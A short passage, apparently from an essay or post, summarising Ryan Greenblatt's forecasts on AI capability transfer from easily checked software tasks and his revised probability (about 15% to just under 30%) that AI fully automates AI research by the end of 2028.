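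Weak transfer could also end suddenly if models that are good only at checkable work found a training method that needs far fewer attempts. Greenblatt gives this kind of acceleration some weight but not a great deal. He nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%, because of how well models did on easily checked software. He didn't go higher partly because most AI research needs either expensive experiments or good taste, and he thinks AI is at least several years from matching the best human experts at getting the most out of those experiments.
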